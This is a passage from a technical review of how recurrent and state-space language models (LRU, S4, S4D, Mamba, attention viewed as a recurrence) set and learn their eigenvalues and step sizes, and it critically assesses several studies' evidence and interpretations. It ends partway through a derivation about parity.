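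The LRU's parameterisation largely removes this problem for the magnitude, as the last column shows. A given change in ν multiplies the timescale by the same factor for fast and slow modes. Orvieto and colleagues emphasise two other advantages. Separating magnitude from phase suits Adam, the optimiser they use, and the double exponential keeps every magnitude below 1. Without that bound, a mode with magnitude 1.001 would grow by a factor of about 13 million over the 16,384 steps of Path-X.

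The state is still sensitive to phase. For a mode with a timescale of 1,000 steps, a phase error of 0.001 radians changes the state by about 70 per cent. Such a mode responds strongly only to frequencies within about 0.001 radians of its own. Training may therefore provide little information about whether a distant frequency would work better, which could explain why the initial phases matter so much.

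Orvieto and colleagues tested these choices one at a time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for three tasks from the Long Range Arena.

| Recurrence | Images as pixels | ListOps | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 72.2 | 50.4 | chance |
| Diagonal, real and imaginary parts trained | 86.5 | 58.8 | chance |
| Diagonal, magnitude and phase trained | 85.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| Magnitude also kept below 1 | 87.2 | 59.4 | 93.5 |
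| Starting ring also tuned | 88.1 | 59.4 | 94.4 |
| Input also normalised (the LRU) | 89.0 | 60.2 | 95.1 |

The first two models start with the same distribution of eigenvalues, apart from finite-size effects, but differ by 14 points on images, so the result depends on how a model stores its eigenvalues as well as on where they start. On Pathfinder, a smaller version of Path-X with 1,024 pixels, the largest gain came from guaranteeing stability. Without that guarantee, accuracy on images fell when the outer radius of the ring exceeded 0.9. With it, the radius could be as large as 0.99.

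Normalisation made a small difference on these three tasks but a decisive one on Path-X. Orvieto and colleagues found that, without normalisation, the initial loss rose as the eigenvalues approached the unit circle, and a narrow range of initial phases was not enough to solve Path-X.

### Memory at the start of training

*Memory Determines Learning Direction* gives a theoretical reason for starting with long memory. Its central quantity is the memory function, the share of the variance of an input from k steps ago that the best linear readout can recover from the current state, assuming random and independent inputs. For a single real mode it equals

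M(k) = (1 − λ²)λ^(2k)

For a single mode with real eigenvalue λ and independent inputs of equal variance, the fraction of the variance of the input k steps ago that can be recovered linearly from the state is (1 − λ²)λ^(2k). With λ = 0.9, this is 0.19 for the current input and about 10^(−10) for the input 100 steps ago. With λ = 0.99, the values are 0.02 and 0.003. The fractions sum to 1 over all lags in both cases, and the sum cannot exceed N for N modes, so a layer can extend its memory further back only by making it less accurate.

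What gradient descent can learn depends on how much of the past input the state retains. Suppose the correct output is the input from 100 steps ago. In the gradient for a mode's readout coefficient, the term that contains the correct output is proportional to λ^100, which is 0.37 for λ = 0.99 but only 0.00003 for λ = 0.9. With λ = 0.9, the update therefore hardly depends on the correct output. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* concludes that the initial memory should be as long as possible, even if it is inaccurate, because training can strengthen a weak trace of an old input.

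This part of the analysis holds the eigenvalues fixed, but the difficulty remains when they can change. For an input 100 steps earlier, the corresponding term in the gradient for λ is proportional to 100λ^99, which is about 37 for λ = 0.99 and 0.003 for λ = 0.9. A mode that starts with a short memory therefore gets almost no direct signal to lengthen it. Real inputs are easier to learn from than the theory assumes because neighbouring pixels or words are correlated, so learning a dependence at a short lag may gradually lead the model to a longer one.

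The paper also claims to prove that S4 and S4D are equivalent, because they have the same eigenvalues and the memory function depends only on the eigenvalues. A diagonal model with S4's eigenvalues would have the same memory function as S4, but S4D-Lin and S4D-Inv have different eigenvalues.

The experiments compare trained and fixed eigenvalues in S4D models on all six Long Range Arena tasks, with six runs of each. The table shows the accuracy of the best run for four of these tasks, first with trained eigenvalues and then with fixed ones.

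| Starting eigenvalues | Image | Retrieval | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D-Lin | 86.8 / 87.7 | 84.3 / 90.3 | 89.6 / 89.2 | 92.6 / 93.3 |
| S4D-Inv | 86.4 / 87.3 | 86.3 / 90.6 | 91.0 / 89.9 | 92.2 / 93.2 |
| Random matrix | 82.0 / 73.3 | 90.3 / 90.1 | 87.0 / 82.4 | 87.7 / 82.0 |
| Real, evenly spaced | 78.2 / 68.6 | 89.9 / 89.4 | 79.7 / 76.9 | 82.0 / 66.9 |

Training the eigenvalues clearly helps on the image tasks when they start from a poor choice, but the model still does worse than one with a good initialisation. An S4D model with untrained S4D-Lin eigenvalues beats one that starts from a random matrix and trains its eigenvalues, by nearly six points on Image. The starting eigenvalues matter much less on Retrieval, where the model judges whether two documents are related. Many spectra work for tasks like this, so we may learn little from a trained spectrum about what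 the task needs.

The evidence that fixing good eigenvalues is better than training them is weaker. For both S4D schemes, the best run with fixed eigenvalues beat the best run with trained ones on four of the six tasks, but the trained baselines were poor. Solozabal and colleagues list published results for S4D-Lin with trained eigenvalues, and its scores of 91.0 per cent on Retrieval and 94.0 per cent on Pathfinder are higher than those of both versions here. Fixed eigenvalues are competitive and made training faster on several tasks, but they do not clearly outperform well-tuned trained ones.

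*Memory Determines Learning Direction* also plots the eigenvalue magnitudes before and after training on Pathfinder. They started near 1 and stayed there, while the readout weights changed a lot. The paper's explanation is that magnitudes above 1 make the output explode, so training can adjust values near 1 only slightly. But a slight change in magnitude can change memory a lot. A mode that moves from 0.9995 to 0.995 looks almost stationary on such a plot, although its timescale falls from 2,000 steps to 200. Training did lengthen the memory functions, so the eigenvalues played some part in learning.

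### Training can choose among modes without moving them

If a layer starts with modes that cover many timescales and frequencies, training can adapt it to its task by giving large weights to the useful modes and small weights to the rest, while changing the eigenvalues little. Results from Solozabal and colleagues suggest that this happens in image models.

A four-layer S4D-Lin model was trained to classify 32 × 32 colour images, read one pixel at a time. Its learned kernels had peaks at lags that are multiples of 32, where they pick up pixels from nearby rows. The importance of each of the 512 channels was measured by its greatest amplification at any frequency. Only some channels in the first layer had non-negligible amplification, and their step sizes all lay within a narrow part of the starting range. Most of the other channels did almost nothing, so a histogram of all the channels' timescales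 would mainly show how they were initialised.

Their next test casts doubt on how much long memory this task requires. They retrained the model with each kernel cut to 32 values, covering lags 0 to 31, and accuracy did not change. A kernel this short cannot reach the pixel directly above the current one, which is 32 steps back, though four layers together reach back 124 pixels. Keeping only the first recurrent layer also preserved most of the accuracy. S4D-Lin's accuracy dropped from 90.4 to 64.5 per cent when the pixels were put in a fixed scrambled order. The model evidently relies on local structure, even though the benchmark is meant to test long-range memory.

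The initialisation scheme also remained visible in the eigenvalues after training on these images. S4D-Lin's eigenvalues formed spiral-like clusters, S4D-Inv's spread more evenly around the circle, and S4D-DFouT's stayed distributed around the half-circle where they started. The three schemes nevertheless reached similar accuracies of 90.4, 90.7 and 89.9 per cent respectively, which is strong evidence against inferring the task from the overall shape of a spectrum. Initialisation still affected performance, as assigning the phases at random reduced accuracy to 85.7 per cent.

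Earlier work reported that S4D-Lin fails on Path-X, but Solozabal and colleagues reached 96.0 per cent accuracy by raising the largest starting step size from 0.01 to 0.1. They argue that the model needs a step size of at least 2/128, or about 0.016, for its lowest non-zero frequency to match the 128-pixel rows of the image. Yet *Memory Determines Learning Direction* used the original range of starting step sizes and reached 92.6 per cent with trained eigenvalues and 93.3 per cent with fixed ones, so the proposed minimum cannot be a requirement, though a wider range may make the task easier.

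### Spectra across six architectures

In the broadest comparison, Rickenbach and colleagues trained S4, the LRU, Mamba-2 and three kinds of attention model on five tasks, and plotted histograms of eigenvalue magnitudes before and after training. The attention models used softmax attention, which is the standard kind, or linear or norm attention, which replace its normalising step with simpler ones. The tasks were classifying images as pixel sequences (CIFAR-10), judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDb), ListOps, MQAR, and predicting the next token in Wikipedia articles (WikiText). The table gives accuracy in per cent for every task except WikiText, for which it gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

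| Model | CIFAR-10 | IMDb | ListOps | MQAR | WikiText (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 89.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | under 1.5 | 74.3 |
| LRU | 68.9 | 86.1 | 40.1 | under 1.5 | 60.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 66.6 | 86.8 | 53.9 | over 99 | 40.1 |
| Linear attention | 44.7 | 63.7 | 40.9 | under 1.5 | 39.5 |
| Softmax attention | 32.8 | 62.1 | 39.7 | over 99 | 34.4 |
| Norm attention | 48.7 | 66.4 | 41.5 | under 1.5 | 43.0 |

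On CIFAR-10, IMDb and ListOps, the more successful models had many eigenvalues near 1, at least in the first layer, and few near 0. On MQAR and WikiText, where it helps to keep some tokens and discard others, eigenvalues near 0 were more common in successful models. S4 and the LRU rarely had eigenvalues near 0, and both did badly on these two tasks. Mamba-2 had eigenvalues near 1 and some near 0, and did reasonably well on all five tasks.

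Rickenbach and colleagues interpret this pattern as a match between the spectrum and the memory that a task requires. But with only six models per task, the effect of the eigenvalues can't be separated from other differences between the architectures. S4 and the LRU apply the same recurrence to every token, so they cannot select by content, which could explain their failure at MQAR whatever their eigenvalues. They also use a different input encoding from the other four models. The cropped-kernel result described above also weakens the interpretation, because a task that models can solve with 32 lags per layer is poor evidence that eigenvalues near 1 serve long memory.

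The summary measure is also very coarse. In their correlation plots, Rickenbach and colleagues count every eigenvalue from 0.7 to 1 as close to 1. An eigenvalue of 0.7 has a timescale of under three steps and one of 0.999 has a timescale of about 1,000, so this category includes both modes with almost no memory and modes with enough memory to span an entire CIFAR-10 image. The histograms use finer ranges, and cumulative plots use none. The main histograms show only one head for each multi-head model, but an appendix adds the other heads and three more random seeds, so a lucky choice of head or run is a less serious worry than the confounding between architectures.

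ListOps provides the weakest evidence of the five tasks. No model exceeded 55.5 per cent accuracy, and Rickenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not have learned a good spectrum for the task. All the models avoided eigenvalues near 0, as one might expect when every token matters, but they performed too poorly for us to infer which eigenvalues the task requires.

#### Changing the architecture

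A more direct experiment gave Mamba-2's decay a fixed step size but kept its input coefficients dependent on the token. All its eigenvalues then stayed within a narrow range close to 1 during training, and on ListOps it behaved much like S4. This suggests that Mamba-2 does not need token-dependent decay on this task, although the original was only 1.6 points behind S4 and so had little room to improve. Amo Alonso and colleagues had found that pushing a selective model's eigenvalues towards the unit circle made it perform worse. The two results can both be right, because fixing the decay also removes its variation from token to token.

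Rickenbach and colleagues also added parts to the attention models. When a separate gate multiplied each layer's output, fewer eigenvalues lay near 0 on IMDb and MQAR, perhaps because the gate did some of the selection instead. A convolution over neighbouring tokens moved eigenvalues towards 0, and with it a single layer of softmax attention or Mamba-2 could solve MQAR. There were exceptions, including softmax attention on ListOps, which developed eigenvalues near 0 only with a gate. These interventions are better evidence than comparisons between architectures because most of the model stays the same. They show that a layer's spectrum depends on what the parts around the recurrence do, so the same task can produce different spectra in otherwise similar models.

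### Attention as a recurrence

The comparison with attention depends on a choice of coordinates. Causal attention adds up contributions from all tokens so far and divides the result by a normaliser η_t, which in softmax attention makes the weights sum to 1. Rickenbach and colleagues place this division inside the state. The eigenvalue at token t is then

λ_t = η_(t−1) / η_t

If the normaliser goes from 10 to 100 and back to 10, the eigenvalue is 0.1 at the first change and 10 at the second. Values near 0 have been described as selective forgetting, and values above 1 as re-amplification.

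But attention produces the same outputs if the state holds the undivided sum and the readout does the division. Every eigenvalue is then exactly 1, which is how *Memory Determines Learning Direction* describes attention. The two versions differ by a rescaling that varies from token to token, the same kind that made a decaying mode appear permanent in an earlier example. Mamba's architecture doesn't allow this rescaling, but for attention the analyst can choose either version.

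A low eigenvalue in attention also does not favour new tokens over old ones. The gain from position s to position t is η_s/η_t, because the intermediate normalisers cancel. The input at s enters the state divided by η_s, so its total factor is 1/η_t, the same for every earlier token. Only the query and keys determine which tokens count more. A Mamba gate with an eigenvalue near 0 erases the old state, whereas attention can recover everything at the next token if the normaliser falls. The attention histograms therefore show how much the normaliser varies, and comparing them directly with Mamba-2's is misleading.

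This affects the result for Olmo-3, a pretrained softmax attention model with 7 billion parameters. Rickenbach and colleagues report that nearly a quarter of the heads in its early layers perform selective forgetting on WikiText, and that this is more common in later layers. The change with depth may be real, but it is a change in the normaliser. They also show only six of the 32 heads in seven of the 32 layers, which they chose to illustrate the two patterns.

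A softmax Transformer that other researchers had pretrained performed far better on CIFAR-10 and IMDb after fine-tuning than the softmax models trained from scratch, yet its spectra closely resembled theirs. Fine-tuning hardly changed its spectra. Rickenbach and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the model to place the same kinds of eigenvalue at the right tokens. That is possible, but it also means that a histogram, which discards the order of the tokens, cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one here.

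In the occlusion test on CIFAR-10, hiding pixels with eigenvalues near 1 harmed classification more than hiding pixels with low eigenvalues. The model used norm attention with an added convolution and classified 61.8 per cent of images correctly. Rickenbach and colleagues hid the same number of pixels from each group in a given image and found the same pattern whether they replaced them with grey, white, black or inverted values. (They give the number of images as 890 in the main text and 790 in the appendix.) But the pattern has an explanation that does not involve memory. Norm attention computes η_t from the current token, and a low eigenvalue means that η_t is larger than the previous normaliser. The layer's output at that pixel is then divided by a large number, so later layers may receive little from that position even when the pixel is not hidden.

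### How far the eigenvalues move

*Memory Determines Learning Direction* reports eigenvalue magnitudes that start near 1 and stay there, while Rickenbach and colleagues find that training does not preserve the initial spectrum. In their experiments, S4's magnitudes started mostly between 0.5 and 1 and became sharply concentrated around 1 on every task they describe. The LRU's started close to 1 but often drifted away, especially on ListOps and CIFAR-10. The spectra of Mamba-2 and softmax attention also ended far from where they started, but linear attention's spectrum largely kept its shape.

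The two accounts agree about where the eigenvalues of S4 and S4D end up, and different starting points could explain why only S4's eigenvalues moved. With the usual step sizes, the eigenvalues of S4D-Lin and S4D-Inv start at magnitudes of 0.95 or more, so their magnitudes have little room to grow. The HiPPO eigenvalues calculated earlier have magnitudes as low as 0.53 for a typical step size, which fits the range that Rickenbach and colleagues report for S4.

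That explanation is uncertain. HiPPO's eigenvalues are real and would lie along a line, but a separate plot by Rickenbach and colleagues shows S4's eigenvalues spread around a circle in the complex plane, with a less pronounced shift than the LRU's. These look more like the eigenvalues of the diagonal part of S4's matrix without its low-rank correction, in which case the plot does not show S4's true modes. Rickenbach and colleagues say the plot needs further investigation.

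The LRU's drift is harder to reconcile with magnitudes that stay the same. The LRU trains each magnitude separately, while in S4D a change in Δ moves all of a channel's modes together, so individual LRU modes may move more easily. The tasks also differ, since Rickenbach and colleagues did not use Pathfinder, the only task for which *Memory Determines Learning Direction* shows the eigenvalues.

Poor training may also explain the LRU's drift. The LRU drifted most on the two tasks where it fell furthest short of its published results, scoring 40.1 per cent on ListOps and 68.9 on CIFAR-10, compared with the 60.2 and 89.0 that Orvieto and colleagues reported. Rickenbach and colleagues fixed the architecture for each task to keep the models comparable, and warn that this may have lowered accuracies. An LRU that reached its usual accuracy might have kept more of its long timescales, or it might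 have drifted just as far. Neither study trained S4, S4D and the LRU on the same task from the same eigenvalues. Doing so would help to separate the effect of the model from that of its initial eigenvalues.

Before attributing a timescale to the task, an analyst should train the same architecture from several different initial spectra and look for modes that recur with substantial weight. If a group of slow modes appears only when the initial spectrum already contained it, and models without it perform equally well, the group probably reflects the initialisation.

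## What the gates of trained models respond to

A trained Mamba model computes a step size for every token in every channel, and anyone who runs the model can record it. A larger step means that the channel erases more of its state and writes the current token more strongly. A large step alone doesn't show that the token is important or surprising. Step sizes in language models vary with some properties of the text, but it is much harder to show what role they play in the model's computation.

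### The bias as a default timescale

The gate adds a trained bias to a number u_t computed from the token, and applies softplus to the sum. When the sum is well below zero, softplus is close to the exponential, so

Δ_t ≈ e^(bias) · e^(u_t)

The bias therefore sets a default step, and each token scales it. A bias of −4.6 gives a default step of 0.01, so a mode with a rate of −1 has a default timescale of 100 tokens. A token with u_t = 2.3 raises the step to about 0.1 and cuts the timescale to about ten tokens. If training raises the bias by 1, every timescale in the channel becomes about 2.7 times shorter at every token.

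This default may not be typical of real text, because u_t need not average zero. The median step over a large sample of text is a safer estimate. The absolute size of a step also means little alone, because halving a channel's steps and doubling its rates gives the same eigenvalues. This rescaling doesn't change the ratios between a channel's steps at different tokens, but an average over channels gives the most weight to those whose steps happen to be large.

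### What theory predicts

*A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives what a gate learns in a simplified model. The model has one Mamba layer, with a single gate value per token, followed by a two-layer network whose output weights stay fixed. The gate has no bias and its weights start at zero, so at first every token erases half of the state. Each token is a noisy copy of one of several orthogonal feature vectors. One vector supports the positive class, another supports the negative class, and the rest support neither.

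In the first kind of data, the label depends on which of the two informative features is more common. Shandirasegaran and colleagues prove that the gate's weights grow along the informative directions and hardly change along the filler ones. In the second kind, each sequence contains two tokens of each informative feature, and the label depends on which pair is closer together. Here the weights hardly change along the informative directions and fall along the filler ones. Informative tokens get larger steps than filler in both cases, but their steps are clearly above the default only in the first. Looking only for unusually large steps would therefore miss the selection in the second.

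The theory also gives bounds on how many samples and training iterations are enough. For majority data, both bounds grow as 1/(α_r − α_c)², where α_r and α_c are the fractions of tokens that support the right and the wrong class. Widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts both bounds by a factor of four.

For the second kind of data, the bound on iterations depends on the difference between two powers of one half, whose exponents are the distances between matching tokens in the two classes. The difference is 0.249 for distances of 2 and 10 but 0.0039 for distances of 8 and 20, which makes the bound on iterations about 64 times larger and the bound on samples about 4,000 times larger. The increases are probably this large in large part because the starting gate halves the state at every token, whereas Mamba's usual initial steps of 0.001 to 0.1 let a mode with a rate of −1 keep 90 to 99.9 per cent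 of its state at each token.

In their conference slides, Shandirasegaran and colleagues suggest that this result helps explain why the order in which a model reads image patches matters. They cite another group's results on microscope slides, where reading the patches along a path that keeps neighbours close together gave 89.3 per cent accuracy and reading them row by row gave 87.0 per cent. This is weak support, because each figure has a reported spread of about two points.

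The theory is useful as a proof that gradient descent can train a gate to select. It is less informative about language, where a token's relevance often depends on a question that comes after the gate has set its step for that token.

### Step sizes and reading times

In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) treat the step size as the time Mamba spends on a word and test whether it predicts how long people spend reading the word. The analogy is loose because Mamba does the same amount of computation for every token, and a large step only moves the state further.

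The reading times come from two datasets. In Natural Stories, 181 people read ten stories totaling 10,245 words, pressing a key to reveal each word. In OneStop, 180 people read 30 articles while an eye tracker followed their gaze. OneStop provides two measures: first-pass time, which ends when the eyes first leave a word, and regression-path time, which ends when they first move past it to the right.

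For each layer, Yamamoto and colleagues averaged the step size over channels and used it in a linear regression to predict reading times averaged over readers. The regression also included the step sizes at the two preceding words, because a difficult word often slows readers down on the words that follow. They then added controls for word length, frequency and position, and for surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives a word. Surprisal from GPT-2, an older Transformer, is one of the best-known predictors of reading time.

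| Mamba model | Reading measure | R² of the best layer alone | Layers that still improve predictions after all controls, including GPT-2 surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million parameters | Key presses | 0.18 | 8 of 24 |
| 130 million | First pass | 0.04 | 21 of 24 |
| 130 million | Regression path | 0.01 | 20 of 24 |
| 2.8 billion | Key presses | 0.22 | 26 of 64 |
| 2.8 billion | First pass | 0.03 | 61 of 64 |
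| 2.8 billion | Regression path | 0.01 | 42 of 64 |

R² is the share of the variance in reading times that a regression explains. On the stories, GPT-2 surprisal alone reaches 0.21, so the best layer of the larger Mamba model does about as well. The controls together explain about 53 per cent of the variance, and adding the smaller model's best layer raises this to about 54 per cent. The effect beyond the controls is statistically solid but small. In the abstract of the published version, Yamamoto and colleagues call the step size "a powerful predictor", which fits the comparison with surprisal much better than the gain over the controls.

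#### Differences between layers

Most layers of the smaller model take larger steps at the start of a sentence and where a large grammatical unit begins or ends. Layers 16 and 17 respond much less to these boundaries, and their steps tend to shrink as a story goes on. Without controls, these two layers also predict reading times on the stories best, with R² values of 0.14 and 0.18, while no other layer exceeds 0.08. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that they maintain information about the whole story, perhaps in a way that parallels human memory.

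A less interesting explanation is that people doing this kind of task often speed up as they go, so anything that declines through a story will correlate with their reading times. This would explain why layer 17 loses most of its predictive power once the regression includes the controls, one of which is position, and why neither layer stands out on OneStop, where readers do not press a key for each word. A linear control for position may not remove the whole trend, so the remaining effect could still partly reflect readers speeding up.

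A gate that responded only to the preceding full stop, and not to difficulty, could also produce some of the same correlation. Yamamoto and colleagues do not describe excluding words at sentence boundaries from their regressions. *The Impact of Token Granularity on the Predictive Power of Language Model Surprisal* (2024), which predicts reading times from Mamba-2 models, leaves these words out when it analyses key-press data.

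The directions of the effects also fit poorly with the idea that the step measures how long a word takes to process. With surprisal controlled, a larger step in layer 17 predicts slightly faster reading of the current word and slower reading of the next two. Delayed processing could explain the slowdown on later words, but one would not expect faster reading of the current word. In layers 0 to 2, a larger step predicts slower reading of the current word.

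The correlation therefore shows that step sizes contain information about the text that also relates to reading time. It does not show which property of the text the gate responds to, or whether the model would predict text worse if its step sizes no longer varied with that property.

#### Do these layers hold the story?

To support their account of layers 16 and 17, Yamamoto and colleagues compare exp(a), the eigenvalue a mode would have at a step size of 1, across layers. Most values in the model are near zero, but these two layers have a larger share near 0.5. The difference is notable because a value of 0.5 corresponds to a rate of −0.7, and the slowest rate in Mamba's usual initialisation is −1. But without the step sizes, it does not establish that these layers have a long memory. A mode with a rate of −5 has an exp(a) of only 0.007, yet at a step size of 0.01 its timescale is 20 tokens.

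Yamamoto and colleagues also set the input coefficients of one layer at a time to zero, which keeps that layer's state empty, and had the model repeat a six-digit number from the start of a text of 600 to 1,000 tokens. Accuracy fell notably when the layer was 0, 7, 13, 16 or 17, and for layers 0 and 17 it was zero even at 600 tokens. The task evidently depends on these layers' recurrences. But keeping the state empty removes the effects of B, C and the gate together, so the experiment does not test the step sizes. They acknowledge that some of these layers may simply be essential for processing text of any kind.

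They also offer a theoretical link between step size and uncertainty. If random noise enters the continuous system, more of it accumulates over a longer step, making the next state less predictable. This is correct, but it depends on noise that they added and Mamba does not have, so it does not explain why trained gates open at sentence starts.

### A bottleneck in one layer's bias

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that information has to pass through a bottleneck in a different layer of the 130-million-parameter model, layer 20, and that this layer's step-size bias is largely responsible for the bottleneck.

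Their main measure comes from stochastic parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weights into components of which each input uses only a few. They compute an entropy for each layer, which is higher when importance is spread more evenly over the components. It is 1.19 in layer 20, compared with 1.02 in layer 19 and 0.92 in layer 21. In their conference slides, Mohan and colleagues report a bottleneck at a similar relative depth in all five sizes of Mamba:

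| Parameters | Layers | Bottleneck layer | Depth (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 24 | 20 | 83.3 |
| 370 million | 48 | 40 | 83.3 |
| 790 million | 48 | 41 | 85.4 |
| 1.4 billion | 48 | 43 | 89.6 |
| 2.8 billion | 64 | 53 | 82.8 |

The regularity is interesting, but it is unclear what the measure means. The paper treats the entropy peak as the sign of a bottleneck, but according to the slides, high entropy means diverse information flow and low entropy means a bottleneck. By that definition, layer 20, where entropy peaks, would be the least likely bottleneck.

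#### From the layer to the bias

Three observations support the case for the bias. Its attribution score, an estimate of its influence on the output, was higher in layer 20 than in the layers on either side at all three checkpoints. Its gradient was small, which Mohan and colleagues interpret as a sign that the parameter settled early and stayed fixed while the rest of the network adapted. Ablating the bias changed the model's predictions enormously, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 813.

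A small gradient is weak evidence, because it also occurs when a parameter hardly matters. The ablation divergence of 813 is hard to interpret. If it were an average per token in natural units, the altered model would be giving the original's likely tokens probabilities of around e^(−813), so it is probably a sum or a rescaled value. One table lists this divergence and the gradient of 0.072 as properties of layer 20, while another lists them as properties of that layer's bias, so it is unclear whether Mohan and colleagues removed the bias alone.

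Another ablation seems to contradict this one. Removing the activations of layer 20 raised accuracy from 63.5 to 77.0 per cent, while removing those of layer 19 or 21 lowered it to 33 or 32 per cent, respectively. Mohan and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that layer 20 restricts information. But a layer whose removal helps this much seems unlikely to be one that the model relies on to pass information forward.

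The silencing experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues is an independent check on a model of the same size, and it found that layer 20 was not among the five layers whose recurrence mattered most for recalling the number. This counts against the idea that long-range information has to pass through the state of layer 20. It doesn't rule out every kind of bottleneck, because information can bypass a recurrence through the path around the layer.

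#### What the interventions changed

Mohan and colleagues then tried to relieve the bottleneck by multiplying activations in layer 20 by 5 or 2, without retraining. They report an average improvement of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks. In the smallest Mamba, accuracy in finding a fact hidden in a text of 1,000 tokens rose from 84 to 92 per cent.

This intervention did not change the bias or any step size. Mohan and colleagues call the activations they scaled "Delta-sensitive", but they chose activations that varied a lot between texts, and 668 of the 768 candidates qualified. Activations can vary because of B, C or the input as well as the gate. Hyena, one of the seven models, uses long convolutions and has no step size of this kind, so correcting a step size could not explain an improvement there. The results for Mamba are also inconsistent. The main results include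 a 17.5 per cent gain on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but a comparison of layers gives 72.5 per cent for steering at layer 20, the same score as without steering.

Stable-Mamba, a redesigned model trained from scratch, performed better than Mamba. It combines seven changes, including updates at several timescales, extra gates and sparse attention, and Mohan and colleagues did not test them separately. Mamba's step-size bias is fixed after training, but it sets only the default timescale, which the token-dependent part of the gate adapts to the input. Mohan and colleagues argue instead that the fixed bias prevents Mamba from adapting its timescale, and that Mamba therefore needs changes like those in Stable-Mamba.

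The interventions are evidence that changing the activations of layer 20 affects performance, but the role of that layer's step-size bias has only been inferred. A direct test would shift the bias by the same amount in layers 19, 20 and 21, and measure overall accuracy and the distance over which the model can recall information.

### A gate trained on market data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) show how easily an analyst can mistakenly find meaning in a gate. They trained a six-layer Mamba to predict five-day returns for fifty large American companies, using daily data from 2004 to 2025. They expected the model's step sizes to adapt to market regimes (periods of rising, falling or flat prices).

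An earlier version of the work seemed to confirm this. In it, Roy and colleagues concluded that layer 2 detected crises, that layers 3 and 4 filtered out noise, and that nearly all of the 512 channels in a layer carried information about the regime. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at once. A classifier using these features identified the regime with an F1 score of 1.00, the maximum.

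The perfect score came from two leaks. A statistical model had defined the regimes from market returns, volatility and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and the Mamba model received some of the same variables as inputs. The Mamba model also had an extra output trained to match the regime labels. When Roy and colleagues removed three overlapping inputs and the extra output, the score fell to 0.398. Either leak alone gave no more than about 0.40, so the perfect score required both.

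The remaining score of 0.398 is not evidence of learned structure either, because a simple classifier on the raw inputs reached 0.435 and the same procedure on an untrained Mamba reached 0.364. This test was still imperfect because the inputs included recent market volatility, so Roy and colleagues also defined regimes from indicators that the model never received. The score on these labels was 0.343, barely above the 0.315 for random features.

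#### What remained of the gate's response

The differences in the gate almost disappeared. In every layer, the average step size lay between 0.717 and 0.732 in all three regimes, and the gap between rising and falling markets was below 0.01. The regime still accounted for 6 to 17 per cent of the variance in a layer's average step. By the usual conventions, 17 per cent would be a large effect, though Roy and colleagues call the effect small. But the step itself varies very little, and a 1 per cent difference in it has almost no effect on what the state keeps.

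These averages are also close to 0.693, the value of softplus at zero, where a gate without a bias would start, so training may hardly have moved them. At a step of 0.72, a mode with a rate of −1 has a timescale of 1.4 days, while the regimes lasted 47 days on average. Some channels may have had much smaller steps, but a typical channel would have needed rates far slower than −1 to hold a regime in its state.

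Roy and colleagues also tested whether sudden jumps in the step size signalled a change of regime. At the best threshold, 2.4 per cent of the signals were correct, compared with 2.1 per cent when they shifted the dates of the true changes at random. Chance could easily explain the difference.

The study is strong evidence against its own earlier claims, which had passed tests with shuffled labels and on held-out periods. It is weaker evidence about gates in general, because the model could not predict returns, and a model that finds nothing useful in its inputs is unlikely to learn a meaningful gate.

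### Testing an interpretation by changing the gate

None of these experiments changed the step size at chosen tokens and measured the effect on the output. To test whether large steps at the start of a sentence clear the previous sentence from the state, an analyst could replace those steps with each channel's median step size and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If they do, names and topics from the previous sentence should influence the next few predictions more strongly after the replacement. Making the same replacement at other tokens with equally large steps would show whether sentence starts are special.

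Because the step size controls both erasing and writing, the analyst should also change the two separately:

h_t = exp(Δ_keep · a) h_(t-1) + Δ_write B_t x_t

For a mode with a rate of −1, lowering only Δ_keep from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the share of the old state that survives from 61 to 95 per cent. Lowering only Δ_write by the same amount makes the new input ten times weaker. If only the first change affects the predictions, the gate matters there because it erases the old state, and if only the second does, it matters because it strengthens the current token, which B_t could also do.

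Most of the selection among tokens may come from B and C. Suppose one token has a step of 0.05 and another a step of 0.01, but the product of B and the later C is 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. For equal inputs and before any decay, the first contributes 0.005 and the second 0.01, so a map of step sizes would show a larger value for the token with less influence.

An analyst could compare the two explanations by holding every step at its channel's median while B and C vary, then holding B and C at their averages while the steps vary. If the model keeps more of its accuracy in one condition, that would suggest that the part left varying does more of the selecting. Rickenbach and colleagues trained a Mamba-2 with fixed decay, but their result does not settle the question because it doesn't measure how much a model trained with token-dependent decay relies on that decay.

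Holding a quantity constant can also harm a model simply because such values never occurred in training. Swapping in the step sizes from another token of the same text is a fairer test because it keeps each value within the normal range. A change in one layer also alters the features from which every later layer computes its step sizes. Running the test once with those later step sizes recomputed and once with them held at their original values would separate a gate's direct effect from its effect through other gates.

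## Sign changes and rotations, and what they let a model track

A Mamba gate can only multiply a mode by a number between 0 and 1. This lets it keep or discard information, but some tasks need updates that change a stored value without weakening it. The simplest is parity, where the model must track whether the number of 1s so far in a string of bits is odd or even.

### Parity needs a sign change

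Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, solve parity with one real mode that starts at 0:

If the token is 0: h_t = h_(t-1)

If the token is 1: h_t = −h_(t-1) + 1

The state is 1 after an odd number of 1s in the input and 0 after an even number. The eigenvalue is 1 at each 0 and −1 at each 1, where the update also adds 1 to the state. This addition is needed only because the state starts at zero. The state's difference from 0.5 changes sign at each 1 and stays the same at each 0.

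Now suppose that every eigenvalue is positive, and give the layer nothing but 1s. The tokens are identical, so the layer uses the same eigenvalue λ and writes the same value b every time. After k tokens the state is

h_k = b(1 − λ^k)/(1 − λ)

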